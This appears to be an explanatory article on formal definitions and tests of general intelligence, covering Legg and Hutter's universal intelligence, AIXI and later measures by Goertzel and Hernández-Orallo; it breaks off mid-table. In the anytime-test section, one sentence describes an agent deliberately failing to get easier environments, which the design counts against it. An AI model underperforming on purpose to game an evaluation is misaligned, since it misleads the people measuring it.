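# Formal definitions of general intelligence and the breadth they require

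## What a definition of general intelligence has to settle

General intelligence is competence across many kinds of task, rather than skill at one. Psychologists use the phrase for something they measure in people, and AI researchers use it for something a machine might have. Some AI researchers have tried to define it precisely enough to cover people, dogs and computer programs alike. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the idea with chess. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. Since Deep Blue won under the ordinary rules, Kasparov's advantage under altered ones must come from something other than strength at chess. Legg and Hutter call it flexibility, and they count it among the most important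 differences between humans and the AI systems of their day.

### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter describe people, animals and programs in the same terms, which they take from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error. An agent is any system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is whatever it interacts with, which may be as large as a world or as small as a game of noughts and crosses. The environment also sends a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

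Their example is a game in which a player repeatedly guesses whether none, one or two of a pair of tossed 50-cent coins will land heads. A right guess wins both coins and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guesses are its actions, the fallen coins are its observation, and the winnings are its reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so always guessing "one" is as good as any strategy. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81 per cent of rounds and one head in 18 per cent, so a player who keeps guessing "one" loses more than four rounds in five. A player who keeps count will notice the bias and switch to guessing "two", but with fair coins the two players could not have been told apart by their winnings.

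Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, use a reward instead of telling the agent what to do, because explaining a goal takes language, which is too much to assume even of a dog, and building the goal in would limit each agent to one. An animal trainer avoids these problems by using treats. The dog always wants the treat, but the trainer decides whether it comes for fetching a stick or for sitting still. Similarly, the agent always pursues reward, but the rule that produces the reward can represent winning a game or solving a puzzle. This rule is part of the environment, so a full description of an environment also describes a task. A drawback of this simple approach is that a low score alone doesn't distinguish an agent that failed at the task from one that never worked out what the task was.

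### One ability or several

Psychologists have asked since the early twentieth century whether competence at different tasks has a common source. Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test, such as reasoning, tend to do well on others, such as language, spatial thinking and pattern recognition. He named the common factor g, for general intelligence. Louis Thurstone argued instead for seven "primary mental abilities", among them verbal comprehension, facility with numbers and perceptual speed. Howard Gardner later went further and treated the components as separate intelligences, including musical and bodily intelligence.

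The two camps are easier to reconcile than they look. The g factor, as Legg and Hutter observe, summarises a correlation between scores, which does not rule out distinct underlying abilities. Many psychologists now accept a hierarchy with g at the top and more specialised abilities below it. A person can have a high g, which helps with everything, and also a particular gift for music. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, a flexible capacity to deal with new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill that a person has built up. An adolescent may equal an adult in fluid intelligence but have much less crystallised intelligence.

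None of this carries over directly to machines. A modern IQ score measures where someone stands in a population whose average score psychologists have set at 100. Machines don't form a stable population, because some outperform others by orders of magnitude and each advance in technology shifts the whole distribution. Legg and Hutter therefore wanted an absolute scale, and they turned from the tests to psychologists' definitions of intelligence.

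Psychologists often define intelligence in terms of novelty. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70 definitions, including Walter Bingham's "the ability of an organism to solve new problems", James Drever's "the capacity to meet novel situations, or to learn to do so", and Herbert Woodrow's "the capacity to acquire capacity". Legg and Hutter used the collection to form their own definition of intelligence, which is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Not all of the 70 definitions require that breadth. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky required only "the ability to solve hard problems", which the chess computer Deep Blue arguably had.

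### Narrow AI and AGI

The roboticist Brooks (2018) recalls that AI took its inspiration from human-level performance, and he thinks this goal attracted most researchers for the field's first sixty years. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that researchers nevertheless typically kept to a single domain, because competence at everything from cooking to mathematics is daunting to build. Games were a popular choice from the start, and in the 1990s the field had commercial success with separate problems such as speech recognition. "Narrow AI" became the usual name for these single-domain systems.

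The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) comes from outside AI research. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on the danger of a new arms race, written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He meant systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise require a human mind, such as running a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in these jobs.

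Others had independently coined the phrase "artificial general intelligence" before it caught on. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities, under the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he asked friends for a less controversial title, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The problem with "Real AI", Goertzel says in the MIRI interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), was that "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense". The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but that term implied that other AI was weak, which poorly described Deep Blue's chess. In philosophy, "strong AI" also already referred to John Searle's thesis about whether a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel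 also liked that the new name echoed the g factor.

Goertzel was less happy with the word "general". He thought every real system would be better at some problems than at others, so none would ever be totally general, though some could be more general than others. Researchers still disagree about whether to treat generality as a matter of degree. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI systems, Morris and colleagues sorted capabilities into two classes in 2023, narrow and general. In 2025, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that this division was too blunt and proposed five levels, based on how wide a range of tasks a system has mastered.

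### Four choices

An exact definition of "a wide range of environments" has to specify which environments belong in the range. It could include every task that a computer can simulate, only the mental tasks that people perform, or only tasks that are useful to someone. Human tasks are the popular choice. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition centred on humans cannot be called general, while defenders of the human standard reply that people are the only available example of general intelligence. The tasks could also come from existing intelligence tests, but those tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker is not a bundle of special routines for answering IQ questions. This assumption is safe for a person or an ape but not for a program. Legg and Hutter note that such a bundle might earn a respectable IQ while being nearly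 useless at anything else.

A definition must also set how much each task counts towards the overall score, because this weighting can change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system scores 90 on logic puzzles and 40 on language, and another scores 60 on both. If the two subjects count equally, the first system leads by 65 to 60. If language counts for three quarters, the second leads by 60 to 52.5. Designers of human intelligence tests face the same decision when they choose how many puzzles and how much vocabulary to include, and Legg and Hutter attribute their choices to culture, values and theoretical outlook. Equal weights don't avoid the decision, at least for an infinite list of tasks, because any fixed positive weight, however small, adds up to infinity over infinitely many tasks, so some tasks must count for more than others.

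A definition must also specify when to score an agent. A young child learns faster than an adult, but the adult can do more, so which one counts as more intelligent depends on whether one scores current performance or the ability to acquire it. Legg and Hutter give a numerical example. One agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every round. Another spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the explorer 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and stays ahead, so the ranking depends on when scoring ends. Most standard intelligence tests are static. They record what a person can solve on the day, and a quick learner with little schooling may do badly on them. In a dynamic test, the examiner gives feedback after each problem and watches how the person adapts. Dynamic tests cost more and are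 more open to examiner bias, though tests of machines could use an automated examiner. Legg and Hutter favor measuring learning. They argue that solving a hard problem at once may reflect experience, and that solving it eventually may only require trying every possibility, so they locate intelligence in the speed of adaptation.

The last question is whether a definition should limit resources such as computing time and memory. Kurzweil defines intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. The AI researcher Pei Wang writes of a system's ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter leave such limits out of their definition because they consider them either superfluous or wrong. They argue that if limits on computation are an unavoidable fact about the world, the definition need not mention them, and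 that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that no one would rank a rat with human-level abilities above a human just because its brain is smaller. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table would count as intelligent if it succeeded in a wide enough range of environments, whereas a definition that limited memory could exclude it. Although their measure doesn't limit computation, it does reward efficient use of experience, since an agent that needs fewer observations to learn a task loses less reward along the way.

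### Definitions and tests

A definition states what intelligence is, and a test is a procedure for estimating how much of it a system has. Legg and Hutter use an analogy from mathematics to explain why the two should be kept separate. An infinite sequence of digits is random, roughly, if it contains no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so people run a set of statistical tests and call a sequence random if it passes them. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could have constructed a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. They use the comparison to defend a definition of intelligence that no computer can evaluate exactly, though a tester could still estimate an agent's score from a sample of environments.

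Alan Turing's imitation game is the reverse case, a test without a definition. Judges exchange typed messages with a computer and a human and try to tell which is which. The outcome depends on the judges. In one such contest, a judge mistook a person for a computer because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring proposed dropping the distinction between test and definition by defining intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Some proposals combine a test with a formal account of what it measures. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test asks the taker to continue sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and a mathematical measure of complexity determines how hard each item is.

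Disputes about AGI are easier to follow when definitions are kept separate from tests, because repairing a flawed test does not resolve a disagreement over definitions. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to assess the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions that score task performance. He concludes that the leading proposals measure different quantities rather than giving rival estimates of the same one.

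Legg and Hutter count an agent's success in every computable environment and give simpler environments more weight. Goertzel measures how general an agent is separately from how well it performs. François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill at novel tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues set the standard at the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult, and Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades systems on both depth of performance and breadth. Writers on superintelligence usually mean an intellect that far exceeds humans in nearly all domains. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* proposes replacing generality as the aim with fast adaptation to useful tasks.

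## Universal intelligence, or success summed over all computable environments

Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition of intelligence, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", into a formula that gives any agent a single number, its universal intelligence. They required breadth because they read the psychologists' emphasis on learning and novelty as implying that an environment can surprise the agent. An intelligent agent must therefore cope with a range of possibilities that nobody can list in advance, though it need not be the best at any one of them. To write the formula, they had to decide what counts as success in one environment, which environments to include and how to combine the results.

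### Success in one environment

The agent and the environment take turns in a series of rounds, each with a reward between 0 and 1. An agent, written π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment, written μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. In the coin-guessing game with fair coins, a guess of "one" wins with probability 1/2 under μ, and the simplest good π makes that guess with probability 1. The definition doesn't restrict how an agent chooses its actions, so π can stand for a computer program or a person pressing buttons.

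An agent's success is the total reward it can expect, but over endless rounds that total may be infinite, in which case a mediocre agent and a brilliant one would tie. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually solve this by discounting, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. If each round of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 when it is ten rounds away and about 0.004 at a hundred. An agent scored this way gains little from planning more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter object that for every such horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five rounds ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Discounting would also make their definition of intelligence depend on the rate chosen.

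They considered a discount that makes an agent look further ahead as it gets older, much as people do, but chose the simpler approach of admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. For example, an environment might give a reward of 1/2 for the right action in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. The value of an agent in an environment is then its expected total reward, a number between 0 and 1, and each environment determines how much early and late success count.

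Legg and Hutter defend the cap on rewards against the objection that the real world has no such cap. They argue that a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, as pain is when someone touches a hot stove, rather than something the universe supplies. Whoever specifies the interpretation can therefore cap the reward.

### Which environments to include

Legg and Hutter wanted the largest possible set of environments. They could not include every conceivable probability rule, because some have no finite description. No computer could run such an environment as a test, and most would have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. They therefore admitted only computable environments, those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. This set is still infinite, with no upper limit on complexity. It also includes environments that involve chance, such as the tosses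 of a fair coin, because a very short program can give the probability of heads even though no program can predict the tosses.

Whether this set covers the world we live in depends on physics. Legg and Hutter point out that no known physical law is incomputable in this sense. Chaotic systems are computable, though they may be very hard to compute. Quantum computers are faster at some tasks, but an ordinary computer could eventually do anything they can. If physicists discovered an incomputable process, Legg and Hutter expect that a new model of computation would follow and that they could rebuild the definition on it. Even without a new model, computable approximations would stay accurate across a huge range of situations.

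### Why simpler environments count for more

Since nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments, some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter choose the weights by considering the agent's point of view. An agent never knows for certain which environment it is in, and many hypotheses will fit what it has seen. For example, most people expect the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 to continue with 10. However, the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and then gives 58. People prefer 10 because they apply Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. People who set intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they treat using the razor as part of intelligence. If simpler environments carry more weight, agents that favor simple explanations will do better overall.

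More intelligent agents will not do better every time. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for a "yes" and loses it for a "no". By the 13th note any sensible player is answering "yes", but unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, because it was the best bet on the evidence. Since luck can decide the result in a single environment, they average an agent's performance over many.

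Complexity here is different from difficulty. An environment that produces an intricate stream of observations can be very complex, yet it is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between explanations of an environment, so the weights have to depend on the environment's complexity, however simple the winning strategy is.

Legg and Hutter measure the complexity of an environment μ by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print it. A long string of random digits usually has no description much shorter than itself. Program lengths depend on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine shifts every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but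 that can be enough to change which of two agents ranks higher.

The last step turns complexity into a weight. Each bit of a program can take two values, so Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for every extra bit. An environment of complexity K gets a weight of 2 to the power −K. The complete formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

Υ (capital upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and Σ denotes the sum over all of them. V(π, μ) is the total reward π can expect in environment μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. The weights add up to at most 1, so universal intelligence lies between 0 and 1. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment.

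### An example with three environments

If only three environments existed, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits, their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1024. The table shows the value each of three imaginary agents achieves in every environment, and the agent's weighted total.

| Agent | 2-bit environment | 3-bit environment | 10-bit environment | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the 10-bit environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | about 0.001 |
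| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Specialist in the 2-bit environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The generalist scores about 230 times as high as the first specialist, though it is not perfect at anything. But it scores lower than the other specialist, which can do one very simple thing and fails at everything else. A weighted sum therefore favours breadth but requires it only for high scores, because no environment can contribute more than its weight. In this example, an agent needs some success in both of the simpler environments to score above about 0.251. Legg and Hutter make the same point about the full measure when they say that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones.

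The halving of weights also concentrates the score in the simplest environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would carry about 95 per cent of the total weight. A genius who was bad at simple things would therefore score badly. They also question whether an agent that solves everything up to 20 bits and nothing beyond is more intelligent than one that does fairly well everywhere.

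### Ranking agents from random to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check the formula against intuition by ranking a series of agents. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest among those not trying to fail. It collects some reward because some environments reward it regardless of what it does, but it never exploits a pattern.

Their next agent is Deep Blue. Its value in chess is very high, but chess has a tiny weight because its rules need a long description. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention that even noughts and crosses takes about 40 rules in the language used to describe games to general game-playing programs; the rules of chess are far longer. Deep Blue achieves next to nothing outside chess, so it is like the 10-bit specialist, except that its environment has a much longer program.

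Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very crude learner. This agent keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and how much reward came next. When it meets a familiar observation, it takes the action with the best record nine times in ten, and otherwise it acts at random. It could not play chess well, but it can learn something in almost any environment with a pattern, simple or complex, whereas Deep Blue misses even trivial regularities in the most basic environments. The table-learner therefore has the higher universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter think this is the right result for a measure of general intelligence, because it ranks a machine that fails outside one domain below one that has a little success in many.

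Better agents add memory and foresight. In one environment, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one, so it only has to alternate "up" and "down". The table-learner cannot discover this because it doesn't record its earlier actions, but a version that remembers the last two rounds can. In another environment, the agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there earns a small reward, climbing earns none, and sliding down in the next round earns 16 times what resting in that round would. An agent that looks only at the next reward will mostly stay at the bottom, while one that adds up the next two will climb. Each new agent can do everything the previous one could and more, so Legg and Hutter expect it to score higher. They argue this informally, without calculating the scores, and concede that it is usually hard to prove which of two more sophisticated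 agents would score higher.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, achieves the maximum possible score because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around it. AIXI considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience so far and gives the simpler ones more credence, in proportion to 2^(−K). It then works out every way the future might unfold and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter proved that AIXI's performance converges to the best possible in any environment where a general agent can achieve this. But AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can build it.

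Legg and Hutter do not know where humans belong on this scale. People would spot the pattern in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. They suggest that people's universal intelligence may not be that high compared with that of some learning algorithms, and that experiments would be needed to find out.

### Judging by behaviour alone

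Because the formula depends only on what an agent does, it faces two well-known objections. One is Block's lookup table, which Legg and Hutter accept as intelligent if it succeeds widely enough. The other is John Searle's Chinese room, in which Searle imagined himself following a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese so well that people outside take him for a speaker, though he understands none of it. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding makes no difference to what a system can do, then its absence has no practical importance, and it isn't clear what the word would mean. If it does make a difference in some well-defined situation, then universal intelligence already takes account of it, because the measure covers all such situations. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and creativity. This reply will satisfy those who want a measure of what machines can achieve, but it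 gives those who think, with Searle, that intelligence is partly a matter of what goes on inside the system no reason to change their minds.

The formula also ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter hold that resource limits do not belong in a definition of intelligence, and they criticize Warren Smith's rival definition on this ground. It scores agents only on problems that a computer can solve reasonably quickly, so a breakthrough that let some agents solve harder problems would not affect their scores. Legg and Hutter consider efficiency important, but they treat it as a separate quantity, the amount of intelligence per unit of computation.

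Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) point out in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that, because the formula ignores computation time, two agents with identical behaviour get the same score even if one needs infinitely more computation and so would never act in practice. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add that if time doesn't matter, building an intelligent system looks easier than it is, because an exhaustive search might be enough. The objection is weak if the formula is meant to define an ideal, where AIXI's unlimited computation does no harm, but much stronger if the formula is used to compare real machines.

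### The anytime test

Using the formula as a test requires finite substitutes for its infinite list of environments and the infinite number of rounds in each, and a computable substitute for its measure of complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe found that limiting the number of environments and rounds would not be enough, because many simple environments always send the same reward and so reveal nothing about the agent. The two researchers therefore admit only environments in which, at every point, some courses of action lead to more reward than others. A draughts position in which every move loses fails this condition, unless the scoring is changed to favour losing slowly.

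They also drop the cap on total reward, because under it most of the reward usually comes in the early rounds, and an agent has to collect it before it has had time to learn. Instead, rewards range from −1 to 1, and every environment must be balanced, which means that random behaviour earns zero on average. A positive score then means that the agent did better than chance, however long the test lasts. They measure an environment's complexity as the length of its program plus the logarithm of the longest time it needs to respond, which a computer can calculate.

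Their "anytime" test adapts to the agent, so the same procedure could test an ape, a person or a very fast program. It starts with an environment of the lowest complexity and gives the agent one microsecond to interact with it. After each environment, the time allowance grows by half. The complexity rises if the agent's average reward was positive and falls if it was negative, in proportion to the size of that reward. No environment appears twice. The tester can stop at any moment, and the agent's score is its average reward over all the environments so far. An agent might try to cheat by failing on purpose so that it gets easier environments and scores well on them, but those failures count against its average.

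The small starting allowance puts slow agents at a disadvantage. At this rate of growth, the allowance first exceeds one second at the 36th environment, about three seconds into the test. A person taking the test would therefore start with more than 30 scores of zero. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that speed matters in a short test but say it matters less as the test gets longer. They also describe a version that counts rounds instead of seconds. Their paper gives the design and the results they expect from different kinds of agent, but no measurements.

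Schaul and colleagues proposed another way to account for time, using games as the environments. A tester would draw games at random from a game-description language, favouring simple ones, and give the agent a fixed time budget for each. Within that budget, the agent could practise unscored for as long as it liked, then switch irreversibly to a scored phase. This would let a tester compare a program that can reason its way through a game immediately with one that needs many practice rounds.

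### Sampling environments at random

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a test and ran it on several agents. They avoided computing complexity by generating environment programs as random strings of bits. A given n-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−n), so short programs appear more often and a plain average over the sample already includes the weights. They call the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient.

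They wrote their environments in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction for producing random values. Because some programs never finish, they discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps to respond in a round. Rewards ranged from −100 to 100, and a random first bit determined whether their sign was reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. For most agents, each test used 10,000 sampled programs.

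With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness had expected. The random agent scored zero. A program that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations scored higher. Three versions of Q-learning did better still. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that learns how good each action is in each situation, taking later rewards into account. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI, scored highest. In shorter trials, all the scores fell and MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Giving MC-AIXI more computation for planning consistently raised its score, while giving it a longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond some point.

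This is the closest thing to a check of Legg and Hutter's informal ranking, and the results agree with that ranking. They also bear on the worry that a handful of trivial environments would dominate the score. Nearly 40 per cent of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had 20 or more, and by about 30 symbols many environments looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. The weight was much less concentrated than in Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's estimate, partly because Legg and Veness had removed programs that failed to read the agent's actions or to write a result. The ranking survived small changes to the language, such as a different number of values for each symbol on the tape. However, they tried only one basic language, and they note that no experiment can prove a test of intelligence correct. Their experiment shows that the measure ranks learning programs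 sensibly, but not whether it would do the same for people.

### Humans against Q-learning

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version of the anytime test on 20 doctoral students and staff from a university department. Each person played in seven environments made up of three to nine connected cells. Two figures called Good and Evil moved through the cells in fixed, repeating patterns and left positive or negative rewards. The players had to work out which figure was which and where Good would go next. They had 20 rounds in the smallest environment and 80 in the largest, 350 in all. The symbols on the screen were neutral, with no skull and crossbones for Evil, so that people could not draw on what they already knew.

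On the same tests, Q-learning averaged a reward of 0.259 and the humans averaged 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). Both did worse in more complex environments.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they took its result against university staff as a sign that the test was not general enough. The team had helped the program by tuning it in advance, trying 400 combinations of settings on environments of this kind, and 20 people are too few to reveal a small difference. But they mainly suspected the choice of environments. Favouring short programs makes simple patterns very likely, and they argue that this leaves little room for rich interaction even in the complex cases. Legg and Veness instead blame the trial's use of simple random patterns, which are well suited to algorithms, in place of environments drawn from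 a universal programming language, as the formula requires.

Someone who accepts the formula could also accept the result. Legg and Hutter had already suggested in 2007 that humans might not score especially high, and a player who can use neither language nor prior knowledge of the world has lost much of the usual human advantage. The trial cannot show whether the test is bad or the result is surprising but true, because anyone who rejects the result is relying on a prior judgement that humans are more intelligent than Q-learning. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues make that judgement openly. They propose giving more weight to environments that require social skills and knowledge built up step by step, so that an environment's weight would no longer depend only on its simplicity.

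## Breadth measured relative to a given world and apart from level of performance

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues proposed weighting environments by more than their simplicity. A year earlier, Goertzel's *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) gave a formula for a more general version of this idea. Because real systems specialise to some degree, Goertzel averages an agent's success over the goals and environments of a given world, with weights chosen to suit that world. He measures the agent's breadth separately.

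### Pragmatic general intelligence

Legg and Hutter's agent has to work out its goal from its rewards, but Goertzel's receives the goal as an extra input. A goal is a rule that turns what has happened so far into a reward, so one environment can serve many goals. He calls the resulting measure pragmatic general intelligence, and restates it in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021):

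Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T), summed over environments μ, goals g and time intervals T

Here ν(μ) is the weight of the environment, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal within that environment. V is the agent π's expected reward during the interval. τ is 1 if the interval is a sensible length for judging the goal and 0 if it isn't.

Two imaginary household robots show why the weightings are separate. The table gives the reward each can expect from three jobs.

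| Robot | Cooking, in the kitchen | Cleaning, in the kitchen | Repairs, in the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Handyman | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Suppose the kitchen has a weight of 0.8 and the workshop 0.2, and cooking makes up three quarters of what the household wants done in the kitchen. The cook then scores 0.60 and the handyman 0.42. If the household starts eating out, and cleaning becomes three quarters of the kitchen work, the cook falls to 0.36 and the handyman rises to 0.58. The scores change only because the household's goals have changed, since the rooms and the robots' abilities are the same.

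Legg and Hutter fix the weights by simplicity, whereas Goertzel leaves them open, so an agent's score depends on the world it is in. His measure therefore lacks the single absolute scale that Legg and Hutter wanted. Goertzel doesn't regard that as a loss, because he thinks no single number can capture intelligence as a whole. His formula covers only skill at achieving goals.

A second version, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides the reward by the resources the agent used to earn it, combining time, memory and energy into one figure. Legg and Hutter had kept efficiency apart from intelligence, and one reason to do so is that the division can rank an agent that achieves almost nothing above one that achieves far more. An agent that earns 0.9 with ten units of resources scores 0.09, while one that earns 0.1 with a single unit scores 0.1. Goertzel mentions an alternative that avoids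 this problem by treating achievement and resource use as separate objectives.

### Breadth as entropy

Both versions are averages, so a specialist can score very well in a world that mostly asks for its speciality. To measure breadth, Goertzel looks at how an agent's success is distributed. He calls each combination of environment, goal and time interval a context. For each context, he takes the agent's reward per unit of resources, multiplies it by the context's weight, and divides by the total over all contexts. The results are shares that add up to 1. The agent's "intellectual breadth" is the entropy of these shares, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread:

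H = −Σ p × log₂ p, where p is the share of success that comes from each context

An agent that is equally competent in eight contexts of equal weight gets an eighth of its success from each, so its breadth, measured as entropy, is 3 bits. An agent that succeeds in only one context has a breadth of 0. If half of an agent's success comes from one context, a quarter from another and an eighth from each of two more, its breadth is 1.75 bits.

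Dividing by the total makes breadth independent of the level of performance. An agent that earns 0.01 in each of the eight contexts has the same 3 bits as one that earns 0.9 in each, if both use resources evenly. Goertzel describes breadth as "largely orthogonal" to capability, and in 2010 he offered his degree of generality as a rigorous way to tell general AI from narrow AI. Oddly, an agent can become narrower by improving. If it earns 0.5 in all eight contexts and then doubles its reward in one of them, its breadth falls from 3 bits to about 2.95, even though it has not got worse in any context.

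Measured breadth also depends on how contexts are divided. A program that plays only chess has a breadth of 0 bits if chess counts as one context, but it may have 3 bits if eight chess openings count as separate contexts.

### Capability and generality from one curve

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, propose a measure of breadth that needs no list of contexts. They use an example to show that how broad an agent looks on such a list can depend on how the test items are grouped. Two agents both average 0.625 on six tasks of four items each. Agent A has some success at every task, while agent B fails two of them completely, so A looks broader. But when the researchers regroup the same items into four subjects, A fails everything in one subject. They then sort the items by difficulty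 instead, and conclude that B is the more general agent because it is reliable on easy items and fails on hard ones, whereas A is about equally unreliable at every level.

Their reasoning is that no agent with limited resources can do everything, so generality has to mean leaving no gaps up to some level of difficulty. To measure it, they plot a curve of the agent's average success, ψ(h), at each difficulty h. Two quantities summarise the curve:

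Capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Generality = 1 / spread, where spread = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability²)

Capability is the area under the curve, which equals the difficulty the agent would reach if its successes filled the scale from the bottom without gaps. Spread measures how far the actual successes depart from that arrangement. The table applies the formulas to three agents on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10.

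| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5 and nothing above | 5 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Solves half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Solves nothing below 5 and everything above | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

For the first agent, the integral of h from 0 to 5 is 12.5. Twice that is 25, and subtracting the square of the capability leaves 0. For the second, the integral is 25, so the same calculation gives 50 − 25 = 25, and the spread is 5. The last column gives generality rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so that tests with different ranges of difficulty can be compared.

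A fully general agent is predictable because if it can solve a task, it can solve every easier one. The more capable of two fully general agents can do everything the other can. The score of the second agent in the table is harder to interpret, because the curve would be the same whether the agent had mastered half the subjects and knew nothing of the rest, or succeeded at random half the time in any subject.

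Generality in this sense doesn't measure how much an agent can do. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which defined an earlier version of the metric, notes that an agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 and one that is perfect only up to difficulty 2 both have infinite generality. A simple assistant that handles every trivial request and nothing else would be fully general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues see separating generality from ability as an advantage. They point out that the brilliant specialist is a familiar idea, but a general system that isn't very intelligent is hard to describe when one term covers both qualities.

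### People, rats and programs

They applied the two measures to existing results from a wide range of tests and to their own maze test. The table shows eight of these analyses, with generality on the normalised scale.

| Test | Who took it | Basis of difficulty | Mean generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Structure of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Complexity of the series | 0.41 | 0.32 |
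| Object recognition | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
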